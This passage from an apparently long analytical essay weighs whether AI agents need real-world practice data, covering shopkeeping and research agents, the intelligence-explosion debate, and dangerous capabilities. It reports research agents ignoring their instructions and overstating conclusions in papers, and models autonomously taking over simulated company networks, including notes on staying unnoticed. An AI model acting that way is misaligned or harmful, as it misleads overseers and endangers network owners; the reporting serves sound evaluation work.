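| Agreeing to illegal deals | No, customers can't propose them | Still a problem |
| Strange breakdowns | Yes | Still happened at times |

Tools and instructions are a likely reason for the improvement in the first row, since an agent that can see what an item cost is less likely to sell it for less. Anthropic doesn't mention training Claude on the shop's records. But it changed the model at the same time as the tools, and the newer models had better general training, so it is unclear exactly how much each change contributed. Running Sonnet 3.7 with the new tools for a month would have helped separate their effect from the model's.

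The failures in the other rows are harder to fix with instructions. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that the agent, Claudius, was still open to manipulation and still made legal errors. In one case, an employee proposed that Claudius buy onions for delivery in January at a price fixed in advance. Claudius and its manager favored the idea until another employee mentioned a 1958 law that bans trading in onion futures. The language model was almost certainly trained on text about this law, but it lacked the habit of checking an unusual deal before agreeing to it. Practice with devious customers might teach that habit, and the customers may not need to be real.

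Agents can also fail at shopkeeping without any difficult customers. In *AutoVend* (2026), an agent manages 20 simulated vending machines that share one warehouse. Four of the five language-model agents did worse than a simple program with fixed rules for stock. Letting the agent use that program might help with this problem, but real conversations with customers wouldn't help much.

### Agents with a week to do research

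In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central question from each of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Neither question had a published answer. The researchers who wrote each paper later graded the agent's paper on the same question as they would a conference submission.

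The first question was whether changing a language model's internal parameters can control its personality traits. The second was how to detect when a model that analyses tables has become less accurate on new data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, web access and additional computing power for experiments.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired rented computers that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished papers. Most collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors. The original authors said the agents' first ideas were similar to their own.

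Reviewers clearly rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had tested good ideas on small or artificial datasets and then given up on them. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried several ways of detecting the loss of accuracy, without success. It then argued in its paper that the model's internal workings offered no useful signal, which its reviewer called "a huge leap".

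Experts graded the papers, so a weak verifier can't explain the rejection, but it may have affected how the agents worked. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds, and it identified many of the faults the experts later found. But it was too lenient, usually giving a "Weak Reject" to papers that the experts dismissed outright. The agents responded to its reviews by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than starting again.

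Poor memory explains some of the smaller failures but is unlikely to be the main problem. Both agents acknowledged instructions at the start about the length of the paper and the time to spend on exploration, then ignored them. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, which reread a file of instructions at every turn. This agent improved on the first attempt by using a real dataset, but its experiments were still too small and it made no original contribution.

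Bad judgement fits the evidence better, though the researchers disagree about whether to call it bad judgement, a lack of creativity or an inability to let go of an idea. The agents also managed their resources badly. The two Claude agents left more than half of their model budget unspent, while GPT-5.6 Sol used up its $3,000 in just over two days and had little money for the almost 100 hours that remained.

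Kirgis and colleagues suspect that agents misjudge time because they have learned from human writing. An agent can revise a paper hundreds of times in a few hours, which a person can't do. If they are right, records of human researchers could make the problem worse, because the agent would learn from them to work at a human pace. It would learn more from records of its own long projects. A developer could run those projects on ordinary research computers with public data, without access to anybody's workplace.

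The difficult part would be grading the research. If AI reviewers can recognise good research, developers could use them as verifiers for RL. But these reviewers mostly rejected the two papers, which were both bad, so nobody knows whether they would have recognised a good one.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading, and they might have preferred their own approach. The original authors had spent months on their projects, and the agents had to submit a paper even if they had found nothing worth reporting. Anthropic restricts what its stronger model, Fable 5, can do in AI research, so the team couldn't test it properly. Some of the lead researchers acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. The team has published the reviews so that others can check its conclusions.

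Research with an exact score can be difficult for agents too. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test based on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR let six models spend up to $10,000 each on improving a recent record. The best two cut the training time by about 1% and 1.5%. Human contributors had needed roughly $2,500 of work for each 1%, so $10,000 might have bought a cut of about 4% from them, although METR says its estimate of the human cost is very uncertain. Timing the training is an excellent way to verify improvements, so better verifiers alone may not be enough.

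### How to isolate missing practice

Researchers can test most of these explanations without training a new model.

| Possible cause | Change that would test it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Weak verifier | Have the people who need the work grade it | Maintainers rejected about half of the patches that passed |
| Missing context | Give the agent what an employee would know | Cost information probably helped the shop |
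| Poor memory | Show the agent its instructions at every step | GPT-5.6 Sol still failed |
| Unreliable judgement | Let an expert make the few most important decisions | None of these studies tried this |
| Missing real practice | Train identical models with and without it | None of these studies tried this |

The last two causes overlap, since an agent may judge badly because it has never done the work. If an expert's decisions fixed the research papers, we would know that judgement was the problem, but we would still need the training experiment to find out whether real practice would improve it.

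Code review would be a good setting for the three-copy comparison suggested earlier for Cursor. The first copy would train on maintainers' real comments on past patches, the second would train on an equal number of comments written by a language model that had read the same projects' guidelines, and the third would get no extra training. All three would then write patches using the same tools, instructions and background documents, and maintainers would judge the patches without knowing which copy had written them.

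The final test should include some projects that are missing from all the training data. If the first copy did better only on projects it had trained on, it would have learned their conventions, which it might have learned more easily from a good set of notes. If it also did better on new projects, it would have learned something general from real reviewers that the simulated ones didn't teach. The developer would still have to check whether more simulated comments removed the difference.

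The experiment would be large but practical. Each copy would need to write about 390 patches for the experiment to reliably detect a difference between acceptance rates of 50% and 60%. That makes 1,170 reviews in total, roughly four times as many as METR paid for.

The same experiment would be much harder for the long, messy jobs that people disagree about most. If each task lasted a month, 1,170 attempts would take almost a century of agent time. The agents could work in parallel, but the developer would have to find 1,170 real clients willing to let an experimental agent work for them for a month.

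## The dispute over data and an intelligence explosion

A month of real work takes a month, and nobody can rerun it a thousand times. Some forecasters expect AI companies to avoid this delay by automating AI research first, because AI systems can do most of that work inside a data centre. The systems would then improve their successors through better software, with little growth in computing hardware, a process researchers call a software intelligence explosion. It would eventually produce an AI that could learn law or logistics from a small amount of data. If agents can learn long, messy work only from large numbers of records of real work, that last step could take years instead of months.

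### Reed's argument from practice

*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) makes the fullest case against a quick intelligence explosion. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, accepts that AI may soon automate AI research but denies that superintelligence in every field would quickly follow. His title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being useful once people aim at it. He expects an isolated AI to improve steadily on its own tests but much less at the work those tests are meant to measure.

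Reed starts from the premise that AI models are good at what their developers have let them practise, which he says is why their abilities are so uneven. He points to Mechanize, a company whose engineers each spend about a week building an environment to fix one observed weakness in a leading model. If models gain abilities one environment at a time, advances in AI research won't automatically make them better at legal work. But practice does carry over to some extent. Training on a few thousand invented tasks, described earlier, made DeepSeek's model better at using tools it had never seen. Reed also notes that Mechanize itself seems to expect RL to start generalising widely, as training on text once did.

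Reed then argues that most work leaves no usable record. People have written a lot about running a company, but the text doesn't contain the steps of running one. He compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Coding is the exception, because the code itself is a record of the work. A more efficient learner wouldn't solve the problem, because even a system that needs a thousand times less data can't learn from records that don't exist.

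One of Reed's examples supports his argument less than he suggests. Claude writes convincing advice about the card game Dominion but, according to Reed, isn't great at playing it. Claude lacks practice, which a developer could provide with a program that knows the rules. "None" is also too strong for office work, where companies already sell their emails and files. Like Spirit's archive, these records leave out a lot, but a learner that could work from fragments could start with them.

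A developer might try to simulate the missing steps, but Reed doubts that anyone inside a data centre could tell whether the simulation was right. Suppose an AI is testing whether a new algorithm has made its successor better at becoming president of the United States. A higher score in a simulated election wouldn't show that the successor would do better in a real one. As evidence, Reed cites the review in which maintainers would have rejected about half of the code that passed its tests. This is a good argument for checking against reality, but checking can take much less data than training. Kabra and colleagues tested their agents on existing sets of real questions and found that the agents had learned a bad search habit.

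Reed's remaining and most ambitious premise, which follows the economist Friedrich Hayek, is that some of the necessary data doesn't exist until a market produces it. He argues that customers reveal what they want by choosing, and before they choose there is nothing to collect or simulate. His example is Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about 12 hours. He spends weeks planning, but his plan is useless within five minutes because the other players don't do what he imagined.

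That argument is convincing about prediction but less so about learning. A good player's plan also fails, and she adapts during the game. An AI that learned quickly enough could enter a market knowing nothing about it and improve after a few hundred sales, as a new shopkeeper does. It would still need real customers, but not necessarily millions of traces. A lot of work also has standards that don't depend on a market's hidden preferences, such as whether a bookkeeper's accounts balance.

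Reed builds on a related argument by Herbie Bradley, quoting his warning against treating AI companies as "a black box separate from the world". Reed also credits Bradley with the point that the tasks themselves may change as companies adopt AI. For example, once agents handle routine refunds, the next agent will be left with the disputes they cannot settle. A simulator built from last year's records would train that agent on the wrong mix of tasks, even if it reproduced last year's work accurately.

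Reed allows for one alternative to selling AI throughout the economy. A company such as Anthropic could build its own factories and have the workers wear cameras and motion sensors. He thinks progress would still depend on how fast real activity happens and how much it costs.

### Scarce experts and slow road tests

Simulated practice also depends on human experts. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds RL environments for several leading AI companies. Some of these environments train models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Designing these tasks takes experts in attacking AI systems. McIntyre told the AI news site Transformer, for its article *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, that there are "only so many top red teamers in the world that you can hire". He also said recordings of experts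 at work are probably too unstructured for current training methods.

Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil, who founded Mechanize, describe the same shortage in *Sweatshop data is over* (2025). They argue that a lack of access to experts' unwritten knowledge now limits AI progress. Until AI can learn by trial and error in the real world, they say, specialists must work full-time for months to put that knowledge into environments. Both companies sell the product they say is scarce, so their claims deserve some skepticism. The shortage is still plausible for fields with few experts, but it is less serious for ordinary software tools, where GPT-5 wrote working environments for under a dollar each.

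Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, known for arguing that AI will spread at the pace of earlier technologies, use self-driving cars as their example. A car company can in principle use the same loop of acting and learning from the results as AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess in hours. But the process has taken decades for cars because safety limits how fast a company can repeat the loop. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a review of their work, explains that each generation of software needs field trials to gather data for the next. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan writes more generally that AI "needs to learn by doing" now that it has used up the internet's data.

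Office agents should be able to practise faster than self-driving cars, because a supervisor can throw away a bad draft of a contract, while a mistake on the road can kill someone. A teenager learns to drive in roughly 20 hours, so the car companies need so much driving partly because of their learning algorithms, which the forecasters expect to change.

But a better learner wouldn't remove the need for road tests. Suppose human drivers have one fatal crash every 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a car does better, a company needs m miles without a fatal crash, where

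e^(−m / 100 million) = 0.05.

That gives about 300 million miles, no matter how quickly the car learned. The same calculation applies to any job in which the worst mistakes are rare and serious, such as approving large payments. Most office work has a lower standard, so an employer can accept an agent after a much shorter trial.

### How much less data people need

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks the most important weakness of current AI is poor sample efficiency, meaning it needs far more data than a person to learn the same thing. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he estimates that a person hears and reads 2,000 words an hour, or about 200 million by adulthood (16 waking hours a day for 18 years gives 210 million). He says leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens and calls the difference "close to a million fold".

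If one word counts as one token, 10 trillion tokens is 50,000 times as much as a person gets, and 100 trillion is 500,000 times as much. A millionfold difference requires 200 trillion tokens, which is towards the high end of Patel's range, but the gap is enormous on any of these figures.

Patel considers two reasons the comparison might be unfair. The first is that people also take in sights and sounds, which might add up to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. But people blind or deaf from birth are just as intelligent, so most of that input can't be essential. The second is that evolution might have done some of the training in advance. He answers that the human genome holds about three gigabytes, too little to store anything like the parameters of a large model. But it could store a good learning procedure, which is what the forecasters hope AI researchers will find.

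Larger models learn more from the same data, so perhaps size alone could close the gap. Patel replies that even unlimited parameters would cut the data requirement only about tenfold, using constants from DeepMind's 2022 paper on a model called Chinchilla. He doesn't show the calculation, but it is short. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues, who wrote the paper, modelled a language model's prediction error as

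L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and E is error that no model can remove. They estimated α at 0.34 and β at 0.28. The computing power used in training is roughly proportional to N × D. For a fixed amount of it, the error is lowest when

αA / N^α = βB / D^β.

The parameter term is then β/α, or 0.82, times the size of the data term, and the two add up to 1.82 times the data term. Unlimited parameters reduce the parameter term to zero. The data term can therefore grow by a factor of 1.82 before the error is as high as it was. Since that term is proportional to D^(−β), the amount of data can fall by a factor of

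(1 + β/α)^(1/β) = 1.82^3.57 ≈ 8.5.

The exact constants don't matter much. If both exponents were 0.34, the answer would be 7.7.

The calculation assumes that developers divide computing power between model size and data in the way that is best for training. In practice, they use smaller models and more data, because smaller models are cheaper to run. In a later study of training data, Patel says leading models are up to 100 times "overtrained" by this standard. If that means 100 times as many tokens per parameter, the parameter term grows to about 3.4 times the data term, and unlimited parameters would reduce the data requirement by a factor of about 200. Patel's tenfold limit may therefore be much too low for today's models. His conclusion still holds, because even a factor of 200 is far short of 50,000, so matching people would take a different way of learning.

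Patel doesn't think poor sample efficiency prevents AI from doing common office tasks. A company can train a model once, at great expense, and spread the cost over billions of uses. The difficulty is with tasks specific to one workplace. In an earlier essay, *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he describes a biologist whose work includes deciding whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that a model could easily learn this. Patel argues that a person learns how her own laboratory prepares its slides, and then one small task after another, without anybody building a training programme for each.

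A commenter on that essay suggests that a large group of AI agents could make up for slow individual learning. If an agent needs 1,000 times as much practice as a person, but 10,000 copies practise at once and pool what they learn, the group learns in a tenth of the time a person takes. This works for refunds, which thousands of copies can handle in parallel, but not for a project that happens once, or for the macrophage problem if only one laboratory prepares slides that way.

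### Better data and better recipes

Whether AI researchers could quickly invent an efficient learner depends partly on how much they have improved learning so far. Reed thinks their record is weak, citing Anson Ho and Beren Millidge, who both attribute much of the apparent progress in algorithms to better data. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho argues that the training compute needed for a given ability falls severalfold each year, but that better data might explain most of the fall. Millidge also wrote in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that real algorithmic advances had perhaps begun to contribute more.

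Patel and Han later investigated this question in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. To represent each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a public collection of text and a public model recipe, which covered things like the model's design and training schedule. They trained small models on different combinations of text and recipe and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest training budget they tried, models trained on the 2025 text matched the score of those trained on the 2019 text with one-twelfth of the computing power. Using the 2025 recipe instead of the 2019 one reduced the computing power needed by a factor of 3.7.

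Patel and Han describe the two kinds of gain as mostly independent. If so, multiplying them should give a combined gain of about 44 times. Yet changing both together improved efficiency by 1.57 times a year, or only about 15 times over six years. Either the gains overlap or the estimates are noisier than they appear.

The models were also tiny by current standards. Patel and Han point out that better recipes mattered mainly because they made very large training runs possible, which their experiment couldn't show. Careful text selection may matter less for big models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text too. Patel and Han also didn't test synthetic data or RL, the source of much recent progress.

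The result supports Reed's doubts about past algorithms, but it doesn't show that progress needs new records from the real world. Most of the better datasets were better selections from the same scrape of the web. Patel and Han report that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said automated researchers could make such improvements by training models on different selections and keeping the best, but this works only until the useful text runs out.

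### Davidson's reply

In September 2026, Tom Davidson, who wrote the Forethought essay on data bottlenecks mentioned earlier, gave the most detailed reply to these arguments. He agrees that today's algorithms would need an impractical number of traces to learn every job. But he expects AI systems doing research inside a data centre to replace those algorithms before companies try to automate most of the economy.

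He mainly distinguishes a trained network from the algorithm that trained it. A network that has learned chess is poor at Go, but the AlphaZero algorithm can learn either game. Researchers developed the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, for text, but it also works for images, sound and robot control. Human learning evolved among hunters on the savanna, and people now use it to learn string theory. The weak generalisation of trained networks, which Reed and Patel both emphasise, is therefore little evidence of how far a new learning algorithm would transfer.

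Davidson suggests four routes to such an algorithm. Researchers could improve training from scratch, extend what a model learns during a task, get more synthetic data from each real example, or find a new approach. They would develop a method on some digital tasks and test it on very different ones, such as World of Warcraft, accounting software and old government IT systems. They would also test it on a few real jobs.

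The new learner would still need real data, but no more than a person does. Davidson proposes that 1,000 people in each occupation record their screens and wear head cameras for four months, which would produce about 330 person-years of data per occupation (he rounds it to 300). Covering 500 occupations would take half a million people. Paying each of them an extra $2,000 a month would cost $4 billion, which is large but not absurd, given that AI companies already spend billions a year on outside data.

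Whether 330 years of recordings are enough depends on the learner. If a person takes two years to learn a job, a learner as good as a person would have more than enough material, but one that needs 1,000 times as much experience would need 2,000 years of it. Each recording also covers only four months, so the recordings would include plenty of routine work and many complete short projects, but none would show both a decision and its consequences two years later. A good learner might connect pieces from different people, as a new manager does when she takes over half-finished projects. Davidson doesn't discuss this gap, which matters most for the longest tasks.

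Forecasts of a fast intelligence explosion can include records of real work well before the new learner arrives. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, a fictional company called OpenBrain pays people to record themselves doing long tasks. It also generates synthetic data where its model is weak, for example in obscure programming languages. The scenario assumes that a company can quickly buy the experience that simulation alone doesn't provide, an assumption that Reed and McIntyre dispute.

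Companies might also refuse to share their data. Davidson thinks most would eventually sell it, or let an AI company train a private model for them, because the gains are so large. He gives a counterexample in a footnote to the Forethought newsletter version. Three sandwich companies each make $1 a year. If all three sell their data, the industry's profits rise to $9. If only two sell, profits rise to $5, but the third company takes $4 because it has the data the AI lacks. The other two are left with $1 between them, down from $2. Even if all three are ready to sell, at least one would get $3 or less and could make more by refusing. Davidson doesn't know how realistic this is, and he still expects AI to be able to do most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion.

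### What Davidson concedes

Davidson's confidence is mainly about what happens after AI has automated AI research. He accepts that a lack of data could significantly delay that automation. AI has vast amounts of code to learn from, but few records of how good researchers choose which experiment to run. If RL continues to generalise poorly, companies may have to record their researchers' screens or build environments for most parts of the job. This concern fits the study by Kirgis and colleagues, in which two of the agents did the engineering well but gave up on good ideas too soon.

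Reed makes the same point more strongly. He told Transformer that AI research includes skills such as running enormous computing clusters and producing chips. Even if every employee of the chip manufacturer TSMC wore a camera and explained their job aloud, he expects developers would need months of recordings, their first attempt to use them would fail, and such delays would add up to several years. Chip production isn't strictly part of a software-only explosion, so this example addresses a broader claim than Davidson's. Clusters are a better example for Reed, although AI companies employ people who run them and can record their work.

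Davidson also expects progress to slow when training data reaches what he calls the human-quality ceiling. Today a company can improve its data by hiring better experts or copying better software. Once AI is more capable than the experts, it must create better examples than any that exist. People can often set and check problems they couldn't solve, so this is possible, but it is harder than recording somebody who already knows the answer.

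New techniques will create a further problem, which Forethought calls a paradigm tax. Current models learned about the Transformer from the huge number of articles, discussions and programs that people wrote about it. If AI invents a replacement, no such material will exist. A human researcher might understand the new idea from the first paper, but a model that learns inefficiently would need many examples of it in use, which would have to be generated. So even an AI that matched human researchers on old methods could fall behind them on methods it had just invented.

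Davidson thinks these problems would slow an explosion without stopping it, and would be surprised if they more than doubled its length. He treats a shortage of computing power separately. Some algorithms improve only when developers train larger models on more data, and he says this could very plausibly block an explosion. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill find that allowing for limited computing power lowers their estimate of the returns to research by about a factor of three, to below the level at which progress would speed itself up. If computing power limits progress more than data does, a shortage of data may not matter much.

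### When a handicap stops acceleration

Davidson expects progress to keep accelerating despite these problems because he thinks each one slows every step by about the same proportion. If two steps would have taken four months and one month, and each takes 50% longer, they take six months and six weeks, so the second is still much faster than the first.

The arithmetic is right, but it depends on the handicap staying constant. The table uses the example of a slower explosion, in which each step would take two-thirds as long as the one before. It shows how many months each step takes under different assumptions about data.

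| Step | No data problem | Every step takes 50% longer | Handicap grows by half each time | Six-month wait for real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 2 | 8 | 12 | 18 | 14 |
| 3 | 5.3 | 8 | 18 | 11.3 |
| 4 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 18 | 9.6 |

In the fourth column the multiplier starts at 1.5 and rises to 2.25, 3.4 and 5.1, which exactly cancels the speed-up. In general, if each step would have taken r times as long as the previous one, and the handicap multiplies by g each time, the steps get shorter only when

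r × g < 1.

Here r is two-thirds, so acceleration stops when g reaches 1.5. In Davidson's own example r is a quarter, so the handicap would have to quadruple to stop acceleration. His conclusion is therefore safest if the explosion would have been very fast anyway, which is part of what his critics doubt.

The paradigm tax seems unlikely to be a handicap that keeps growing by half. Each new technique arrives without a library, but a better learner needs a smaller one, so the handicap should shrink. Davidson himself says that AI will eventually be able to learn a new idea from a write-up, as people do.

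The effect of the human-quality ceiling is less clear. Forethought adds that if data gets gradually harder to improve as it nears the ceiling, today's trend already includes some of the slowdown, and progress could even speed up afterwards. But as AI surpasses its human teachers, they may find its work harder to check. This hardly matters in fields with exact tests, but in other fields AI has to judge its own work, and the research agents' AI reviewers were already too lenient about papers that experts found plainly bad. The handicap could well grow in those fields, although nothing suggests that it would grow by half at every step indefinitely.

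The last column is closer to Reed's argument. If each step has to wait six months for an experiment or for feedback from real customers, better software makes the steps faster at first, but none can take less than six months. Both sides accept this for some problems. Transformer gives the example of medicines that slow ageing, which people might have to take for 60 years before anyone knew whether they worked.

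For AI research, a constant or shrinking handicap looks more likely than a growing one, because a company can watch its own researchers and try its methods immediately. For learning to manage people or sell a new product, a fixed wait looks more likely. An explosion in AI research could then happen while skills in other jobs improved only as fast as real results came in. Reed and Davidson disagree less about this than their titles suggest, since Davidson also says that skills in distant fields may improve much more slowly during the explosion. They mainly disagree about how long those skills would take to catch up.

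### Finding a better learner without broad experience

That depends on whether AI researchers can find a highly sample-efficient learning algorithm without broad experience of real work. If they can, a few months of recordings might be enough for most jobs. Otherwise, companies must still collect large numbers of traces, one occupation at a time.

Reed doubts that they can, because without a varied set of real problems to try, they could not tell which of two algorithms learns better on such problems. Patel finds it implausible that systems without a child's ability to learn would discover how children learn, when people have failed to do so for most of a century. A reader of Davidson's newsletter makes a subtler version of this objection, arguing that good research judgement has to keep up with a changing field, so an AI might need to learn from about as few examples as people do before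 it could drive an intelligence explosion.

Patel's argument is weaker than it seems, because an AI doesn't have to learn like a child to run thousands of experiments on learning algorithms and keep the ones that work. The reader's objection is harder to dismiss, because somebody has to decide which experiments are worth the computing power.

Davidson's examples of transfer are also weaker than they appear. AlphaZero is general in that it transfers between games, but those games have exact rules and clear winners, and it needs millions of games to master one. The Transformer is also general, but the dispute began because it needs so much data. People are the only example of a learner that is both general and sample-efficient, and they evolved in a real world full of other people with their own plans. Their example shows that a learner from one messy environment can cope with others, but not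 that a learner developed in tidy environments can cope with messy ones. Davidson replies that AI companies would test for transfer deliberately, which evolution never did.

A recent experiment suggests that general progress can replace some specific data even with today's algorithms. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained models on chess games but gave them no training in how to reply to check. One of the larger models gave 48% of its probability to moves that ignored the check, compared with 2% for a model with full training. When the researchers restored the missing training, the best-trained version of each model needed at most 0.8% of the training a new model would have needed to reach the same level. Including a warm-up phase that contained no training in replying to check, the figure was 3% to 7.5%.

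The reduction in training grew as the models improved at chess in general. It was specific to the real rule, because the models already had most of the skill from knowing how the pieces move. When Marosi and Antal scrambled the move labels to create an arbitrary rule of equal difficulty, the same models needed 2.4 to 16 times as much training.

This counts against Reed's view that a lack of specific records leaves a model with nothing, and in favour of Davidson's view that better AI will need fewer records. But replying to check is a small addition to a game the models already knew, and their progress came from more real games. The gains from practice were also narrow. Training on replies to checks by knights, which a player can't block, raised the probability of a legal move in those positions from 57% to 90%. In positions where blocking was the only legal reply, the probability fell from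 39% to 35%. Office work contains many such closely related skills, and customers' reactions are less predictable than the way chess pieces move.

Researchers could test the disagreement more directly, without waiting for an intelligence explosion. They could rank 20 learning algorithms by how quickly each learns a varied set of simulated digital tasks, then give each the same small set of records of real work from jobs not used in the ranking. If the algorithms that learn fastest in simulation also learn the jobs fastest, AI companies could do most of the search for better algorithms inside a data centre, as Davidson expects. If the two rankings differ widely, the companies would need records from a wide range of real work just to tell which algorithm was better.

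## Which dangerous capabilities need real-world practice

If Reed is right, an AI company can't build a system that runs hospitals well until earlier systems have practised in hospitals. That delay would make AI less dangerous only where dangerous skills need the same kind of practice. An agent that can break into a hospital's computer network is a threat even if it couldn't run the hospital well.

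Each of three things weakens the protection that a shortage of records of real work gives against a dangerous capability: an agent can practise the task on a computer, someone can quickly check whether it succeeded, and AI developers already own the place where the real work happens.

| Field | Digital practice | Quick check of success | Developers own the real setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber attack | Yes | Yes, except for staying unnoticed | Only their own networks |
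| AI research | Yes | For speed and test scores, less so for the value of an idea | Yes |
| Biology | Planning and design only | Often not until the experiment is over | Mostly no |
| Persuasion | Yes, in text | For immediate effects | Yes, for chatbots |
| Running an organisation | In part | Seldom | Only their own companies |

### Cyber attack

Much of the public evidence on hacking comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models. It uses cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that an agent tries to take over. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish this range, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It failed on a second range, Cooling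 Tower, which includes industrial equipment.

In May, a newer version of the same model finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Luck may explain part of the rise from three to six on The Last Ones, but a small gain in skill could also explain it. If all 32 steps have to go right and each has the same independent chance of success, that chance needs to rise only from 96.3% to 98.4%.

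AISI planted a route through The Last Ones for the agent to find. AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, has no planted route and much better security. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes Zero Energy as a fictional research company with three separate groups of Windows systems, encrypted internal traffic and software that looks for attacks. The agent starts with a connection to the network but no login, and has to take control of the research systems.

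AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate is probably above 78%, because a model with that rate would succeed 12 times in a row only about one time in twenty. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

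The models are very unlikely to have practised on Zero Energy, which AISI spent five months designing and building. They got through it by forming hypotheses, testing them and writing or repairing their own tools. So they had learned skills general enough to use on an unfamiliar network, which counts against the idea that an agent has to practise on the particular kind of system it will attack.

But nobody outside OpenAI can say what the models practised on instead, because developers don't publish their training data. That data might include simulated networks, public reports of security flaws, customers' coding sessions or records of real attacks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* says AISI increasingly sees hacking skill as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. That is plausible, but the ranges measure only what a model can do,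 so their results don't show where it learned to do it.

They also leave out much of what protects a real company. Zero Energy had no human defenders, real users or cloud services, and AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. A mistake in the set-up let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. He also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. In The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI describes the results as a lower bound on what the models can do.

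Staying unnoticed is probably the part of hacking that most needs realistic practice. In AISI's earlier ranges, agents weren't penalized for actions that would set off alarms. An agent trained there could learn to be careless, much as agents can get away with mistakes when simulated customers don't complain. Developers could add simulated defenders, but good security teams investigate, change their minds and set traps, and a language model may imitate them as imperfectly as it imitates customers.

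Some tests come closer to real conditions. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular, working with OpenAI, describes 226 challenges built on real systems. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. AISI staff used several models to search a staging copy of AISI's research platform, and in two weeks they found and fixed several real problems. Agents also reached real systems in 2026, in some of the incidents that led to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

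### AI research

AI companies hold the records of their own research, including the failed experiments, and can try an agent on live projects as soon as they finish training it. A law firm's refusal to share its files therefore doesn't slow the development of agents that do AI research.

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it estimated that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The gap between 80% and 26% suggests that writing code is only part of AI research and development.

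OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says the company has built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct it and still choose the research priorities. A person had to step in during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

Neither company has reported a sustained doubling in the pace of its research. A simple calculation shows why large shares of automated work needn't produce one. If AI takes over a fraction *f* of the work, does it instantly and leaves the rest unchanged, the pace rises by a factor of

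1 / (1 − f).

A 26% share gives a factor of 1.35, and a doubling would need a 50% share. The real effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, or smaller, because people spend time checking its work.

Judgement is still the weak point, as in the two rejected research papers. But the people with good research judgement already work for the companies that want to record it, so a shortage of records should be easier to fix here than in any other field in the table.

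### Biology

Biology is harder to practise on a computer, because cells have to grow in a real dish. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports the best experiment on whether AI helps with this kind of work, a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. One group could use leading language models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. Both groups attempted laboratory tasks that resemble stages of work with viruses.

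Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real doubling of the completion rate. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group, though this difference could be due to chance.

The trial measured how much AI models helped novices, not what an agent could do alone. It also used models from mid-2025, and newer ones might help more. Still, the result fits the idea that written instructions leave out much of what a laboratory worker learns by hand. AI models might learn some of this from videos and notes of failed experiments, but most AI developers don't run laboratories that produce such records.

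That shortage protects less against trained biologists than against beginners. Trained biologists already have the practical skill and may only want help with planning, which a model can learn largely from text. The trial recruited beginners, so it did not test how this applies to trained biologists.

### Persuasion

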